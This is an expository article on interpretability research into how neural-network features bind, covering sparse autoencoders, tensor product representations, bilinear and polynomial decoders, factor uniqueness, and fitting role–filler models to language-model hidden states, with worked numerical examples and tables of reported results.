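# Bilinear and multiplicative models of how neural-network features combine

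## Features, sparse dictionaries and role–filler binding

Bilinear and multiplicative models describe how the features inside a neural network combine. They belong to interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained network computes by examining its internal numbers. The standard description in that field is a weighted sum of features. This sum shows which features are present but not how they pair up, for instance which colour belongs to which shape. Multiplicative models add products of features to try to recover the pairing.

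### Hidden states and feature directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes one vector for each token, called the hidden state or activation vector at that position. Later layers work only from these vectors, so the vectors must contain any information about the input that those layers use.

A single entry of a hidden state seldom corresponds to anything a person would name, and researchers look for directions instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". The usual assumption gives each feature a fixed vector vᵢ, which enters the hidden state x with some strength aᵢ:

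x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

This is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, nearly all of them later than the 2022 report by Elhage and colleagues that popularised it. The phrase covers a strong claim, that every feature a network uses has a linear direction, and a weak one, that some do. The strong claim is false as stated, since GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak claim is hard to refute because it allows for features that have no linear direction.

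Lee and colleagues therefore want the hypothesis stated for one model, layer, feature and dataset at a time. An experiment on OthelloGPT, a small network trained on moves of the board game Othello, shows why. Linear probes, which classify using a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

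Networks also seem to represent many more features than their hidden states have dimensions, a condition known as superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features, each equal to 1 with a small probability p and otherwise 0, are stored in a single number, x = f₁ − f₂. The positive part of x recovers f₁, and the positive part of −x recovers f₂. This readout is exact unless both features are on, which happens with probability p². They then cancel, and the readout misses both. Taking the positive part, a nonlinear step, is essential because a linear readout of x explains at most half the variance of either feature, however rare the two are. Similarly, two dimensions can hold three features at 120° to one another, with exact recovery whenever only one is active.

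The number of dimensions a network needs depends on the decoder. Suppose at most k of m features are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that the number of dimensions needed to read all m features with linear probes grows roughly as k² log m. Classical results show that roughly k log(m/k) dimensions are enough for nonlinear decoding. In both cases, the number of features can be exponential in the number of dimensions, as long as few are active together.

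Superposition causes interference, where a readout for one feature picks up a little of another. Binding is a separate problem that would remain even if a decoder read every feature perfectly.

### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows the feature directions of a trained network in advance. The most widely used tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). In the notation of Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, it takes a hidden state x with d entries and computes

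z = S(ReLU(Eᵀx + b_enc))

x̂ = b_dec + Dz

Each entry of z is the activation of one latent. There are often tens of thousands of latents, far more than the hidden state has dimensions. Column i of E is a direction in the space of hidden states, and latent i takes a large value when x points along it. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. S enforces sparsity, for instance by keeping the k largest values and setting the rest to zero. The second line rebuilds the hidden state as x̂, which is a constant vector plus the sum of zᵢdᵢ over the few active latents, where column dᵢ of D is the dictionary vector of latent i. Training adjusts E, D and the two offsets so that x̂ comes close to x over a large sample of hidden states.

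This procedure uses no labels, so researchers work out afterwards what a latent responds to by examining the inputs that activate it. The best-known example is a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. When they raised its activation, the model wrote about the bridge. A latent is only an estimate of a feature, and sometimes a poor one. SAEs can split one feature across several latents. Shi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

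Latent i adds zᵢdᵢ to the decoder's output regardless of which other latents are active. No term depends on two latents jointly, so an SAE can express a relation between two features only by giving the relation its own latent.

### The red square and the blue circle

Picture a red square beside a blue circle, and then the same scene with the colours swapped, a red circle beside a blue square. Both scenes contain red, blue, a square and a circle. A network that simply added up the four feature vectors would have the same hidden state for both:

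v_red + v_blue + v_square + v_circle

An SAE with one latent per property would return the same z for both, and multiplying those latents together afterwards could not restore the difference. The missing information is the binding, or which colour goes with which shape. Cognitive scientists have long called the difficulty of representing it the binding problem. The scene is a stock example in that literature. *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* (Ross Gayler, 2004) uses a red square and a blue circle to introduce the problem. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber point out in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) that properties relate to individual objects and not to the scene as a whole, which is why a viewer can notice that green occurs several times, on different things.

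Language has the same difficulty on a larger scale. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that plain addition gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same vector, and does the same for 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. Gayler, following the linguist Ray Jackendoff, says that even a simple sentence involves orders of magnitude more bindings than the usual visual example, counting its sounds, syntax and meaning.

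A network could distinguish the two scenes while still only adding features if it had a separate feature for every combination: red-square, red-circle, blue-square and blue-circle. But twenty colours and fifty shapes need 70 features if represented separately and 1,000 if represented as pairs, and the number becomes enormous for words in grammatical positions. McCoy and colleagues therefore think large language models are unlikely to store their bindings as unrelated atoms. Zhang and McCoy (2026) add in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that, as an explanation, a list of atomic pairs fails to capture how the concepts are related, for example that red-square and red-circle share a colour.

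### Tensor product representations

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) gives a fixed rule for building the vector for "red square" from a vector for red and a vector for square. The work began as a reply to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued that neural networks were inadequate for representing structured thought. Smolensky proposed the rule as a way to design networks. Whether ordinary training produces anything like it is an empirical question, on which McCoy and colleagues now report favourable results for several language models.

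The scheme treats a structure as a set of roles with fillers. A role is a position in the structure, such as subject, numerator or second letter, and a filler is the content that occupies it. Every role and every filler has a vector. To bind filler f to role r, take their tensor product f ⊗ r, which for two vectors is the outer product frᵀ, a matrix containing every product of an entry of f with an entry of r. The tensor product representation (TPR) of the whole structure is the sum over its pairs:

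T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

The representation is still a sum, but each term is now a role–filler pair. Many older networks are special cases. NETtalk, a 1980s system that learned to pronounce English, took in seven letters at a time through seven banks of units, with one unit for each possible letter in every bank. That input is a TPR whose role and filler vectors each contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

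For the coloured shapes, let the shapes be the roles and the colours the fillers, with these vectors:

red = (2, 1), blue = (1, 3), square = (1, 0), circle = (1, 1)

Binding red to square gives a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 0). Binding blue to circle gives rows (1, 1) and (3, 3). Their sum T has rows (3, 1) and (4, 3). The swapped scene, a red circle and a blue square, uses the same four vectors but gives a different matrix, with rows (3, 2) and (4, 1).

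Unbinding means recovering the filler of one role. For the square this takes a vector u whose dot product is 1 with the square vector and 0 with the circle vector, and u = (1, −1) meets both conditions. Then

Tu = red × (square · u) + blue × (circle · u) = red × 1 + blue × 0 = (2, 1)

The matching vector for the circle is (0, 1). Applied to both scenes, the two vectors give the right colours every time:

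| | Red square, blue circle | Red circle, blue square |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of T | (3, 1) and (4, 3) | (3, 2) and (4, 1) |
| Unbind square, with (1, −1) | (2, 1), red | (1, 3), blue |
| Unbind circle, with (0, 1) | (1, 3), blue | (2, 1), red |
| Multiply by the square vector itself, (1, 0) | (3, 4), red + blue | (3, 4), red + blue |

The bottom row shows a shortcut, multiplying T by the role vector instead of searching for u. This recovers the filler, up to a scale factor, when the role vectors are orthogonal. Otherwise the result also includes the fillers of other roles, which Smolensky calls intrusion. He gives the wrong filler's weight, relative to the right one's, as the dot product of the two role vectors divided by the squared length of the role vector in use. In the example that ratio is 1, so red and blue have equal weight and the result doesn't show which one fills the role.

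Exact unbinding requires linearly independent role vectors, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose the scene gains a triangle, with role vector (0, 1). This is the circle's role vector minus the square's, so any u that gives 0 for both the square and the circle also gives 0 for the triangle, and no vector can read out the triangle's colour alone. If two roles had the same vector, T would reduce to (red + blue) ⊗ role, and the two scenes would again have the same T. The number of roles that can be read out exactly therefore cannot exceed the number of dimensions of the role vectors. However, McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can remain accurate in practice when the role vectors are not linearly independent.

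The choice of roles matters as much as the multiplication. If the roles were "colour" and "shape", the red square would be red ⊗ colour + square ⊗ shape, the blue circle would be blue ⊗ colour + circle ⊗ shape, and their sum would again be the same for the swapped scene. Smolensky describes the same failure with pairs of letters: if the roles are "first" and "second", storing ab and cd together gives the same result as storing ad and cb. The ambiguity disappears when the role of a is "followed by b", just as it does when red fills the role "colour of the square". A product inside a network is therefore weak evidence of binding unless its roles are known to separate the objects.

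The outer product of two n-dimensional vectors has n² entries, but a hidden state has only n. McCoy and colleagues therefore flatten T into one long vector and apply a linear map, x = W vec(T) + b. Each pair then adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, so a TPR satisfies the linear representation hypothesis if pairs count as features. An SAE could in principle find one latent per pair. The TPR adds a rule for how those latents relate, since the vectors for red-square and red-circle are computed from the same red vector and the same map W.

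### When one vector has to hold several entities

A network can represent a scene with several vectors. When a language model processes "a red square and a blue circle", the hidden state at "square" can encode red and the one at "circle" can encode blue. Summing the feature vectors within each hidden state is then enough, because the token positions already keep the objects separate.

The problem becomes serious when a single vector summarises several entities. Zhang and McCoy study one such vector in language models, the hidden state at the full stop, where earlier work had found the content of the preceding sentence. After "the actor will see the chef." this vector needs to record that the actor is the subject and the chef is the object. Models that return one embedding per sentence face the same problem by design. OthelloGPT has to represent all 64 squares of a board in each hidden state.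 Ordinary linear probes describe that board with 192 separate directions, one for each of the three possible contents of each square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) object in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* that a set of separate directions leaves out the relational structure.

Experiments on CLIP, a model that encodes images and captions as vectors in a shared space, measure how crowding affects a single vector. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) describes linear classifiers trained to recover the attributes of particular objects in synthetic scenes. Accuracy on image vectors fell from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 with many, while accuracy on text vectors stayed above 0.8. The paper tentatively attributes the difference to captions giving each object its own tokens, whereas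 the image encoder first has to disentangle overlapping pixels. This can only be a partial explanation, because the caption vector is also a single vector and has to hold the bindings once the encoder has finished. The high accuracies mean that the vectors contain binding information, since a pure sum of properties would have left the classifiers guessing among the attributes in the scene.

### Relational composition as a problem for interpretability

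By 2024 SAEs had produced large catalogues of features, but discussions of them rarely mentioned the older work on binding. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) connected the two in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. They argued that the success of feature search is incomplete without an account of how, or whether, networks combine feature vectors to represent relationships, such as the difference between a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. They surveyed mechanisms proposed over several decades, in three broad families: binding with matrices, references across tokens, and "vector symbolic architectures", which include the TPR.

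| Mechanism | Form | What carries the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Additive matrix binding | r = Ax + By | A different matrix for each position in the pair |
| Slots | r = x + A₁y₁ + … + Aₖyₖ | One matrix per slot, for later retrieval |
| Trees | parent = M₁c₁ + M₂c₂, applied repeatedly | The order of the matrix products, which traces a path through the tree |
| Token differences | tᵢ ≈ Atⱼ + b, or distances between tokens after a linear map | The geometry between two token vectors |
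| Pointers | tᵢ + Aᵣpⱼ | The position pⱼ of the related token |
| ID vectors | A_id tᵢ ≈ A_id tⱼ | A matching tag on both tokens |
| Outer products | r = xyᵀ, usually compressed | The products of entries, as in a TPR |
| Binary vectors | r = x ⊕ P(y), with ⊕ as addition modulo 2 | A permutation P of the second vector's entries |

The families overlap, although this layout separates them. Additive matrix binding is a TPR with role vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), followed by a linear map whose matrix is A and B side by side. It also looks like the most natural mechanism for a transformer, the architecture of current language models, because an attention layer adds linearly transformed information from other tokens to the current one.

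Wattenberg and Viégas worried chiefly that such mechanisms would complicate the search for features. Suppose a hidden state has the form x + Ay, where x describes the current token, y describes the previous one, and both are sparse sums of the same m feature vectors vᵢ. If A is random, the vectors Avᵢ are nearly orthogonal to the vᵢ, and a sparse dictionary will probably recover 2m directions, two for every concept. They call the duplicates echo features. Echo features could make a model harder to steer. A probe for toxic text might pick out the echo direction, which describes the previous word, while the most effective intervention would need a different mixture of the original and echo directions. The best vector for predicting a behaviour would then differ from the best vector for controlling it, and several groups had already reported discrepancies of this kind. Outer products increase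 the number of directions further, with up to m² pair directions in place of m.

The opposite failure, which they call dark matter, is information that feature search misses. For example, "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough in the data to get a latent, while "inspiring architecture" is too rare. ID vectors are a harder case because the tag that links "red" to "square" in one sentence could be effectively random and change in the next, since all that matters is whether two tags match. The tag would then correspond to no recurring property of the input, and an SAE trained on one hidden state at a time might not learn a latent for it.

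Wattenberg and Viégas derived these arguments for idealised vectors and called them conjectural. The evidence for tensor-style binding in trained networks was mixed when they wrote: a study of CLIP had largely negative results, and one of recurrent networks had more favourable results. They also found some encouragement in feature dictionaries. One language model's dictionary had a latent for prepositions in scientific and statistical contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no general latent for English prepositions. If entries like these are products of simpler parts, a method that could factor them automatically would shorten the dictionary and show how the parts combine.

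## When multiplying features can recover who has which property

Factoring a feature dictionary into simpler parts can show how its entries relate, but it can recover a lost binding only if some trace of that binding remains.

### Two kinds of loss

For the red square and blue circle, a dictionary with one latent per property gives the code (1, 1, 1, 1). It gives the same code when the colours are swapped, so it loses the binding. A dictionary with one latent per pair, in the order red-square, red-circle, blue-square, blue-circle, gives (1, 0, 0, 1) for the original scene and (0, 1, 1, 0) for the swapped one. This keeps the binding, but because the dictionary has no latent for red, the code doesn't show that a red square and a red circle share a colour.

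*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares the same two codes. An advantage of the pair code is that a later neuron can use just a weighted sum to respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles and white circles. A linear probe for "red" would also succeed on the pair code, since it can add up all the red pairs, but Olah doesn't think such a code has a red feature. A successful probe for a property therefore doesn't show which of the two codes a network uses.

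The pair dictionary is also larger. For n fillers and m roles, it has n × m entries, while a factored code has n + m vectors. Zhang and McCoy study sequences of six symbols drawn from a vocabulary of 20, which gives 120 entries compared with 26 vectors. The Othello board gives 192 entries compared with 67 vectors.

These counts understate the size of the factored code because they leave out the map from products to the hidden state. OthelloGPT's hidden state has 512 dimensions. If the role vectors have 64 dimensions, one per square, and the filler vectors have 3, one per possible content, the map has 64 × 3 × 512 = 98,304 entries, as many as the 192 separate directions contain. The 192 products can then be linearly independent, and if they are, a suitable map can turn them into any 192 directions. The factored form constrains the directions only when the role or filler vectors have fewer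 dimensions than this.

A pair dictionary can also fail to keep the binding. Suppose the vector for red-square is just the red vector plus the square vector, and likewise for the other pairs. Then

v_red-square + v_blue-circle = v_red-circle + v_blue-square

and both pair codes rebuild the same hidden state. As *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) puts the general problem, an encoder needs some principle for selecting one code among the many that fit. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, exclude such cases by definition: if at most k latents are active at once, no combination of up to 2k dictionary vectors may come close to cancelling. Here k is 2, and four vectors cancel exactly with weights 1, −1, −1 and 1. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether trained SAEs meet conditions of this kind.

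In a TPR, the same weighted combination equals W vec((red − blue) ⊗ (square − circle)), which is also the difference between the two scenes' hidden states. With the vectors used earlier, the outer product has rows (0, −1) and (0, 2). The hidden states therefore distinguish which color goes with which shape unless W maps this matrix to zero.

Training can push an SAE to replace separate latents with a combined one. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes how a single "red triangle" latent can replace separate red and triangle latents, with the same reconstruction error and fewer active latents. A penalty on the number of active latents therefore favours the combined latent. So does a common alternative, which penalises the sum of the latents' activations, with dictionary vectors fixed at length 1. If the red and triangle vectors are orthogonal, using both at strength 1 gives a penalty of 2, while using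 a single latent pointing along their sum gives a penalty of √2.

### Products of equal codes are equal

When both scenes have the code (1, 1, 1, 1), every product of latents is 1 in both. Any polynomial or deep network applied to the latents has the same inputs for both scenes, so it gives the same output.

This limits what a polynomial decoder can do. The PolySAE of Koromilas and colleagues keeps the usual SAE encoder and adds products of two and three latents to the decoder. Their leading example is "Starbucks", which a linear decoder with only "star" and "coffee" latents can't distinguish from the co-occurrence of the two. The product of those latents gives the decoder a separate direction for the conjunction, which is useful when a compound means something other than the sum of its parts. But the product is positive whenever both latents are active, so it would also be positive for a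 film star holding a coffee if the same two latents came on. It therefore doesn't show whether the two features belong to the same thing.

Products can recover a binding when the latents carry some kind of tag. Imagine that the features of the nearer object have strength 2 and those of the farther object have strength 1:

| Nearer object | Farther object | Red | Blue | Square | Circle | (red − blue) × (square − circle) |
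|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | Blue circle | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle | Red square | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Red circle | Blue square | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Blue square | Red circle | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

No weighted sum of the four latents can separate the first two rows of the table from the last two, because the codes in each half add up to (3, 3, 3, 3). The expression in the last column separates them perfectly, and expanding it gives only products of two latents. A product could also measure whether two of the ID vectors that Wattenberg and Viégas surveyed match. A multiplicative readout of an SAE's latents therefore depends on the encoder preserving such a tag. If the encoder rounds every activation to 0 or 1, the tag in the table disappears and products can no longer separate the rows.

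### Order and the symmetric part of a matrix

Multiplying the entries of a hidden state, before any SAE has discarded information, avoids the equal-codes problem, but the products don't record the order of the entries. The quadratic form xᵀBx adds up bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all pairs of entries. Since xᵢxⱼ = xⱼxᵢ, the weights bᵢⱼ and bⱼᵢ affect the result only through their sum.

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) simplify the interaction matrices of bilinear layers by replacing each matrix B with its symmetric part, S = ½(B + Bᵀ). This leaves xᵀBx unchanged because the antisymmetric part, A = ½(B − Bᵀ), contributes nothing to it. Transposing xᵀAx leaves it unchanged, because it is a single number, but also reverses its sign, because Aᵀ = −A. It must therefore be zero, so xᵀBx = xᵀSx.

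For example, let dog = (1, 0) and cat = (0, 1), and let B have rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so that it is entirely antisymmetric. Given two separate vectors, the bilinear form xᵀBy is 1 for dog followed by cat and −1 for cat followed by dog. Given the sum (1, 1) twice, it returns 0, and nothing about the order remains. In general,

xᵀBy − yᵀBx = xᵀ(B − Bᵀ)y

so a bilinear form on two vectors is sensitive to order through exactly the part of B that a quadratic form ignores. Attention scores are of this two-vector kind, with a different token supplying each vector.

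A quadratic form can still recover order if x keeps the roles in different directions. In the simplest arrangement, the subject's vector s fills the first half of x and the object's vector o the second. If B has a matrix M in its upper right block and zeros everywhere else, xᵀBx equals sᵀMo. Replacing B with its symmetric part moves half of M, transposed, to the lower left block but doesn't change the result. M can still be antisymmetric, so the form can return 1 for "dogs chase cats" and −1 for "cats chase dogs". However, x already contained the order, and a linear probe could find it there.

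The word "bilinear" also covers methods that never multiply two activations. Lee and colleagues score each combination of square and colour in OthelloGPT as rᵀBf, where r and f are learned vectors for the square and the colour and B is a linear function of the hidden state. For a given square and colour, this is an ordinary linear probe. The multiplication only restricts how the 192 probes relate to one another, so symmetry doesn't affect this method, but its factors may not be unique.

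### Factors that the data do not determine

Put the filler vectors of a scene in the columns of F and the matching role vectors in the columns of R. The TPR is then T = FRᵀ, and for any invertible matrix A,

FRᵀ = (FA)(A⁻¹Rᵀ)

The right-hand side has different fillers and roles but gives the same T. The red square and blue circle gave a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (4, 3), which also equals (2, 1) ⊗ (0, −1) + (3, 4) ⊗ (1, 1). On this reading, red fills the role "square minus circle", and a colour equal to red plus blue fills the role "circle". Landsberg (2009), in *Kruskal's theorem*, states the general rule that writing a matrix as a sum of r outer products is never unique unless r = 1.

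Three-way arrays behave differently. Stack the matrices T from many scenes, and the stack is a sum of terms fₖ ⊗ rₖ ⊗ sₖ, one for each pair, where sₖ lists how strongly pair k occurs in each scene. Joseph Kruskal proved in 1977 that such a decomposition can be unique. Rhodes (2009), in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, defines the Kruskal rank of a matrix as the largest number j such that every set of j columns is linearly independent. If the fillers, roles and scene lists of r pairs have Kruskal ranks k_F, k_R and k_S, and

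k_F + k_R + k_S ≥ 2r + 2

then the decomposition is unique, apart from the order of the terms and the scaling of the vectors within each term. Suppose the only pairs in the data are red-square and blue-circle, and their strengths vary independently across scenes. All three ranks are 2, their sum is 6, and 2r + 2 is also 6, so the condition holds.

It fails as soon as a filler appears in two roles. If red occurs with both the square and the circle, F has two identical columns and k_F is 1. The other two ranks are at most r, so the sum is at most 2r + 1. With all four colour–shape pairs in play, k_F and k_R are both 1 and the sum is at most 6, where the condition demands 10. Kruskal's condition is sufficient and, as Rhodes notes, not necessary in general, which might leave some hope. Landsberg shows that repeated columns really do destroy uniqueness, because terms that share a factor collapse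 to the two-factor case:

red ⊗ square ⊗ s₁ + red ⊗ circle ⊗ s₂ = red ⊗ (square + circle) ⊗ s₁ + red ⊗ circle ⊗ (s₂ − s₁)

This is awkward for the study of binding, since the whole point of a role–filler code is to reuse fillers across roles.

The condition can still hold for a model's weights. PolySAE's quadratic term is a sum of squares (z · uₖ)², each multiplied by an output vector cₖ, and Koromilas and colleagues force the uₖ to be orthonormal to remove rotational ambiguity. Two of the three factors then have full Kruskal rank, so the term has a unique decomposition if no two of the cₖ are parallel. But each uₖ can mix many latents, and it need not correspond to a role or a filler even when the decomposition is unique.

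### What sparsity and labels add

Sparsity can rule out some of the rival factorisations. The odd reading of the red square and blue circle used two terms, the same number as the true one, but its vectors need three terms instead of two for the swapped scene. A rival that is harder to rule out uses red + blue and red − blue as fillers, and square + circle and square − circle as roles. It describes each scene in two terms, though one term has a negative weight in the swapped scene. A scene with only a red square rules out this rival, because it takes one term with the original vectors and four with the sums and differences.

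Results on sparse dictionaries also require varied data. Peng and colleagues prove that a sparse dictionary is essentially the only efficient one if the data contain every combination of features, each in enough different strengths. Any smaller exact dictionary must use at least twice as many latents on some inputs. They give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until a tree appears alone and the person has to add a second word, "nosidewalk". Coloured shapes don't meet the theorem's condition, since a colour never appears without a shape. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches a related result for local optima. Features are stable if the others still reach the extremes of their range when any one of them is off. Features that never switch off together can merge.

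In practice, sparsity seems to determine much of how a sparse autoencoder (SAE) divides activations into latents. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on two text-embedding models and found that about 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. A stable latent may still represent a filler-role pair, so this result doesn't show whether the SAEs had separated fillers from roles.

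The other remedy is to supply the roles and fillers. Zhang and McCoy label each symbol with its position, and Lee and colleagues label each square with its contents. These labels determine which pairs occur, but not the coordinates of the learned vectors. Multiplying every role vector by an invertible matrix G changes no predictions if the map to or from the hidden state undoes G. The angles and distances between learned role vectors therefore depend partly on how training happened to go. Linear relations, such as one role vector being the sum of two others, stay the same under G.

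### Swapped bindings and unseen pairs

Two tests follow from this algebra. One compares scenes that contain the same features bound differently. The other withholds a role–filler pair from training, but includes its filler in other roles and its role with other fillers, and then evaluates the model on the missing pair.

| Code | Same features, swapped bindings | Unseen pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate properties | Fails, identical codes | Recovers both properties, without the binding |
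| One independent vector per pair | Passes | Fails, no vector for the pair |
| Products of shared vectors with few enough dimensions | Passes | Can pass |

A method needs to pass both, since each of the simpler codes passes one. The dimension limit in the last row is the one from the parameter count. If all the products are linearly independent, fitting the training pairs does not constrain the vector for a missing pair.

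An ordinary split into training and test data is not enough for the second test. Zhang and McCoy generate 50,000 random sequences for each task and train on 80% of them, so each of the 120 symbol–position pairs should occur about 2,000 times in the training set. Although the test sequences may be new, they are made of pairs that appear in training, so a plain list of 120 vectors, one per pair, could do just as well on them.

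## Fitting role–filler models to hidden states

To apply these tests to a trained network, researchers fit a tensor product representation (TPR) to its hidden states. They choose the roles and fillers, learn a vector for each, and check whether the network still works when the fitted representations replace its hidden states.

### How the fit works

Let h be a language model's hidden state at the full stop in "the actor will see the chef." Fitting a role–filler model takes five steps.

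1. Describe the sentence as pairs: (actor, subject), (see, verb) and (chef, object). In most studies a person chooses this description.
2. Give each filler and each role a vector. "Actor" has the same vector as a subject and as an object.
3. Build the sentence's TPR and map it to the size of the hidden state: ĥ = W vec(f_actor ⊗ r_subject + f_see ⊗ r_verb + f_chef ⊗ r_object) + b.
4. Adjust the vectors, W and b to minimise the squared distance between ĥ and h over many sentences. The language model itself stays fixed.
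5. On new sentences, replace h with ĥ, run the rest of the network and see whether the output is still correct.

If every sentence in the dataset contains "the" and "will", those words need no vectors of their own, because b can account for them. The fitted model predicts h from the list of pairs alone, whereas a probe or an SAE takes h as input.

Two numbers summarise the result. R² is the share of the variation in the hidden states that the fitted vectors account for. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the vectors predict the hidden states no better than their average does. Substitution accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the network produces the entire output correctly from ĥ.

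### Choosing or learning the roles

The method dates from McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, who called the fitted model a tensor product decomposition network. Later papers call it a tensor product encoder. The 2018 experiments used recurrent networks that read up to six digits into a single vector and then produced an output from that vector. For each network they fitted six TPRs with different roles. A digit's role could be its position counted from the left, from the right or from both ends, its two neighbours, or its place in a tree. In the sixth scheme all digits had the same role, so the TPR recorded no order. The substitution accuracies were:

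| Task | From left | From right | Both ends | Neighbours | Tree | Same role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Interleave the two ends | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Sort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The roles that fit best depend on the task, and a network that only has to sort its input seems to discard most of the input's original order. None of the six role schemes worked well for a network that read and wrote its sequences in both directions.

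The number of parameters, which grows with the number of roles, doesn't explain the differences in fit. In a later version with letters, the neighbour scheme had 729 roles and still did worse than the both-ends scheme, which had 21. A subtler problem, which McCoy and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper, is that position from both ends includes position from the left, so a network that used only position from the left would fit both schemes perfectly. A good fit therefore shows that the chosen roles contain the information the network uses, but they may also contain information it doesn't use.

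The sentence encoders of 2018 gave a much weaker result. For four of them, a TPR that gave every word the same role did nearly as well on most of the tasks tried as one with structured roles. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the encoders' training had not depended much on sentence structure.

Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, learned the roles instead of supplying them. Their model, ROLE, uses a small recurrent network that reads the input and assigns each word a weighted average of 50 learned role vectors, with a penalty that pushes the weights towards a single role. They tested it on a network trained on SCAN, a task that translates commands such as "jump opposite left" into sequences of actions. No hand-made scheme exceeded 44% substitution accuracy, while the learned roles reached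 94.8%. Restricting each word to its highest-weighted role lowered accuracy to 81.7%, but refitting the TPR with those single roles raised it to 92.4%, so blending roles contributed little.

Soulos and colleagues also wrote rules that predicted which role each word would get. This matters because the role a recurrent network assigns can depend on the other words in the command and needn't be a position in the ordinary sense.

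### Digit sequences and short sentences

Zhang and McCoy return to hand-chosen roles because they want to study how a network represents content, which is easier when the content is already known. Their first experiment uses six recurrent networks, three architectures trained to copy the six-symbol sequences described earlier and three trained to reverse them. The fitted TPRs had an average substitution accuracy of 99.97% and an average R² of 0.94. The lowest R² was 0.83, for a plain recurrent network that reversed its input, but its decoder still gave the right answer every time, so the variation this TPR missed evidently had no effect on the output.

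The second experiment uses sentences of the form "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]", with 77 occupations and five verbs, which makes 29,645 sentences. Three of the six models produce sentence embeddings. The other three are language models, for which Zhang and McCoy fit the final-layer hidden state at the full stop. R² on test sentences was 0.94 for ModernBERT, 0.92 for EmbeddingGemma and 0.90 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The language models scored lower, with 0.74 for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.71 for Qwen3-8B and 0.64 for OLMo-2-13B. Zhang and McCoy suggest that this is because language models aren't trained to summarise a sentence in the hidden state at its full stop.

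These sentence fits don't include a substitution accuracy, so they don't show whether the missing 26–36% matters in the language models. In 2026, McCoy and colleagues addressed this for similar sentences. They trained a separate transformer to reconstruct a sentence from the hidden state at its full stop, then gave it fitted vectors instead. It reconstructed subject–verb–object sentences without error for each of seven language models.

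With longer sentences of varying structure, roles based on word order fitted better than roles based on grammar. Oddly, reconstruction was more accurate from the fitted vectors than from the real hidden states (96% versus 71% for the middle layer of GPT-OSS). McCoy and colleagues interpret the fitted vectors as a cleaner version of a structure that the language model implements imperfectly.

They also substituted fitted vectors into GPT-OSS, at all layers and at every token that varied between prompts. On six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, its accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal. This required more elaborate roles, because the hidden state at each token had to include the earlier tokens too. These roles combined the earlier token's position with the current token's, as in "subject noun, as represented at the object's adjective". The number of roles ranged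 from 185 for arithmetic to 3,771 for code.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders computed from the fit

Zhang and McCoy use the fitted TPR to derive several standard interpretability tools. The simplest is the vector analogy. If two sequences differ only in having 5 instead of 1 in second place, all the other terms cancel and their hidden states should differ by

W vec((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r_second)

whatever the other symbols are. Across sentences that differ in the same pair of subjects, the actual differences between ModernBERT embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, where 1 means the same direction. Their similarity to the difference computed from the TPR was 0.94.

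A linear probe for one role takes three steps. The first undoes the linear map, vec(T) ≈ W⁺(h − b), where W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W. The second unbinds role j by multiplying T by its unbinding vector uⱼ. The third takes the dot product of the result with every filler vector, and the highest score gives the predicted filler. With the filler vectors as the rows of a matrix F, the whole calculation is

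scores = F(uⱼᵀ ⊗ I)W⁺(h − b)

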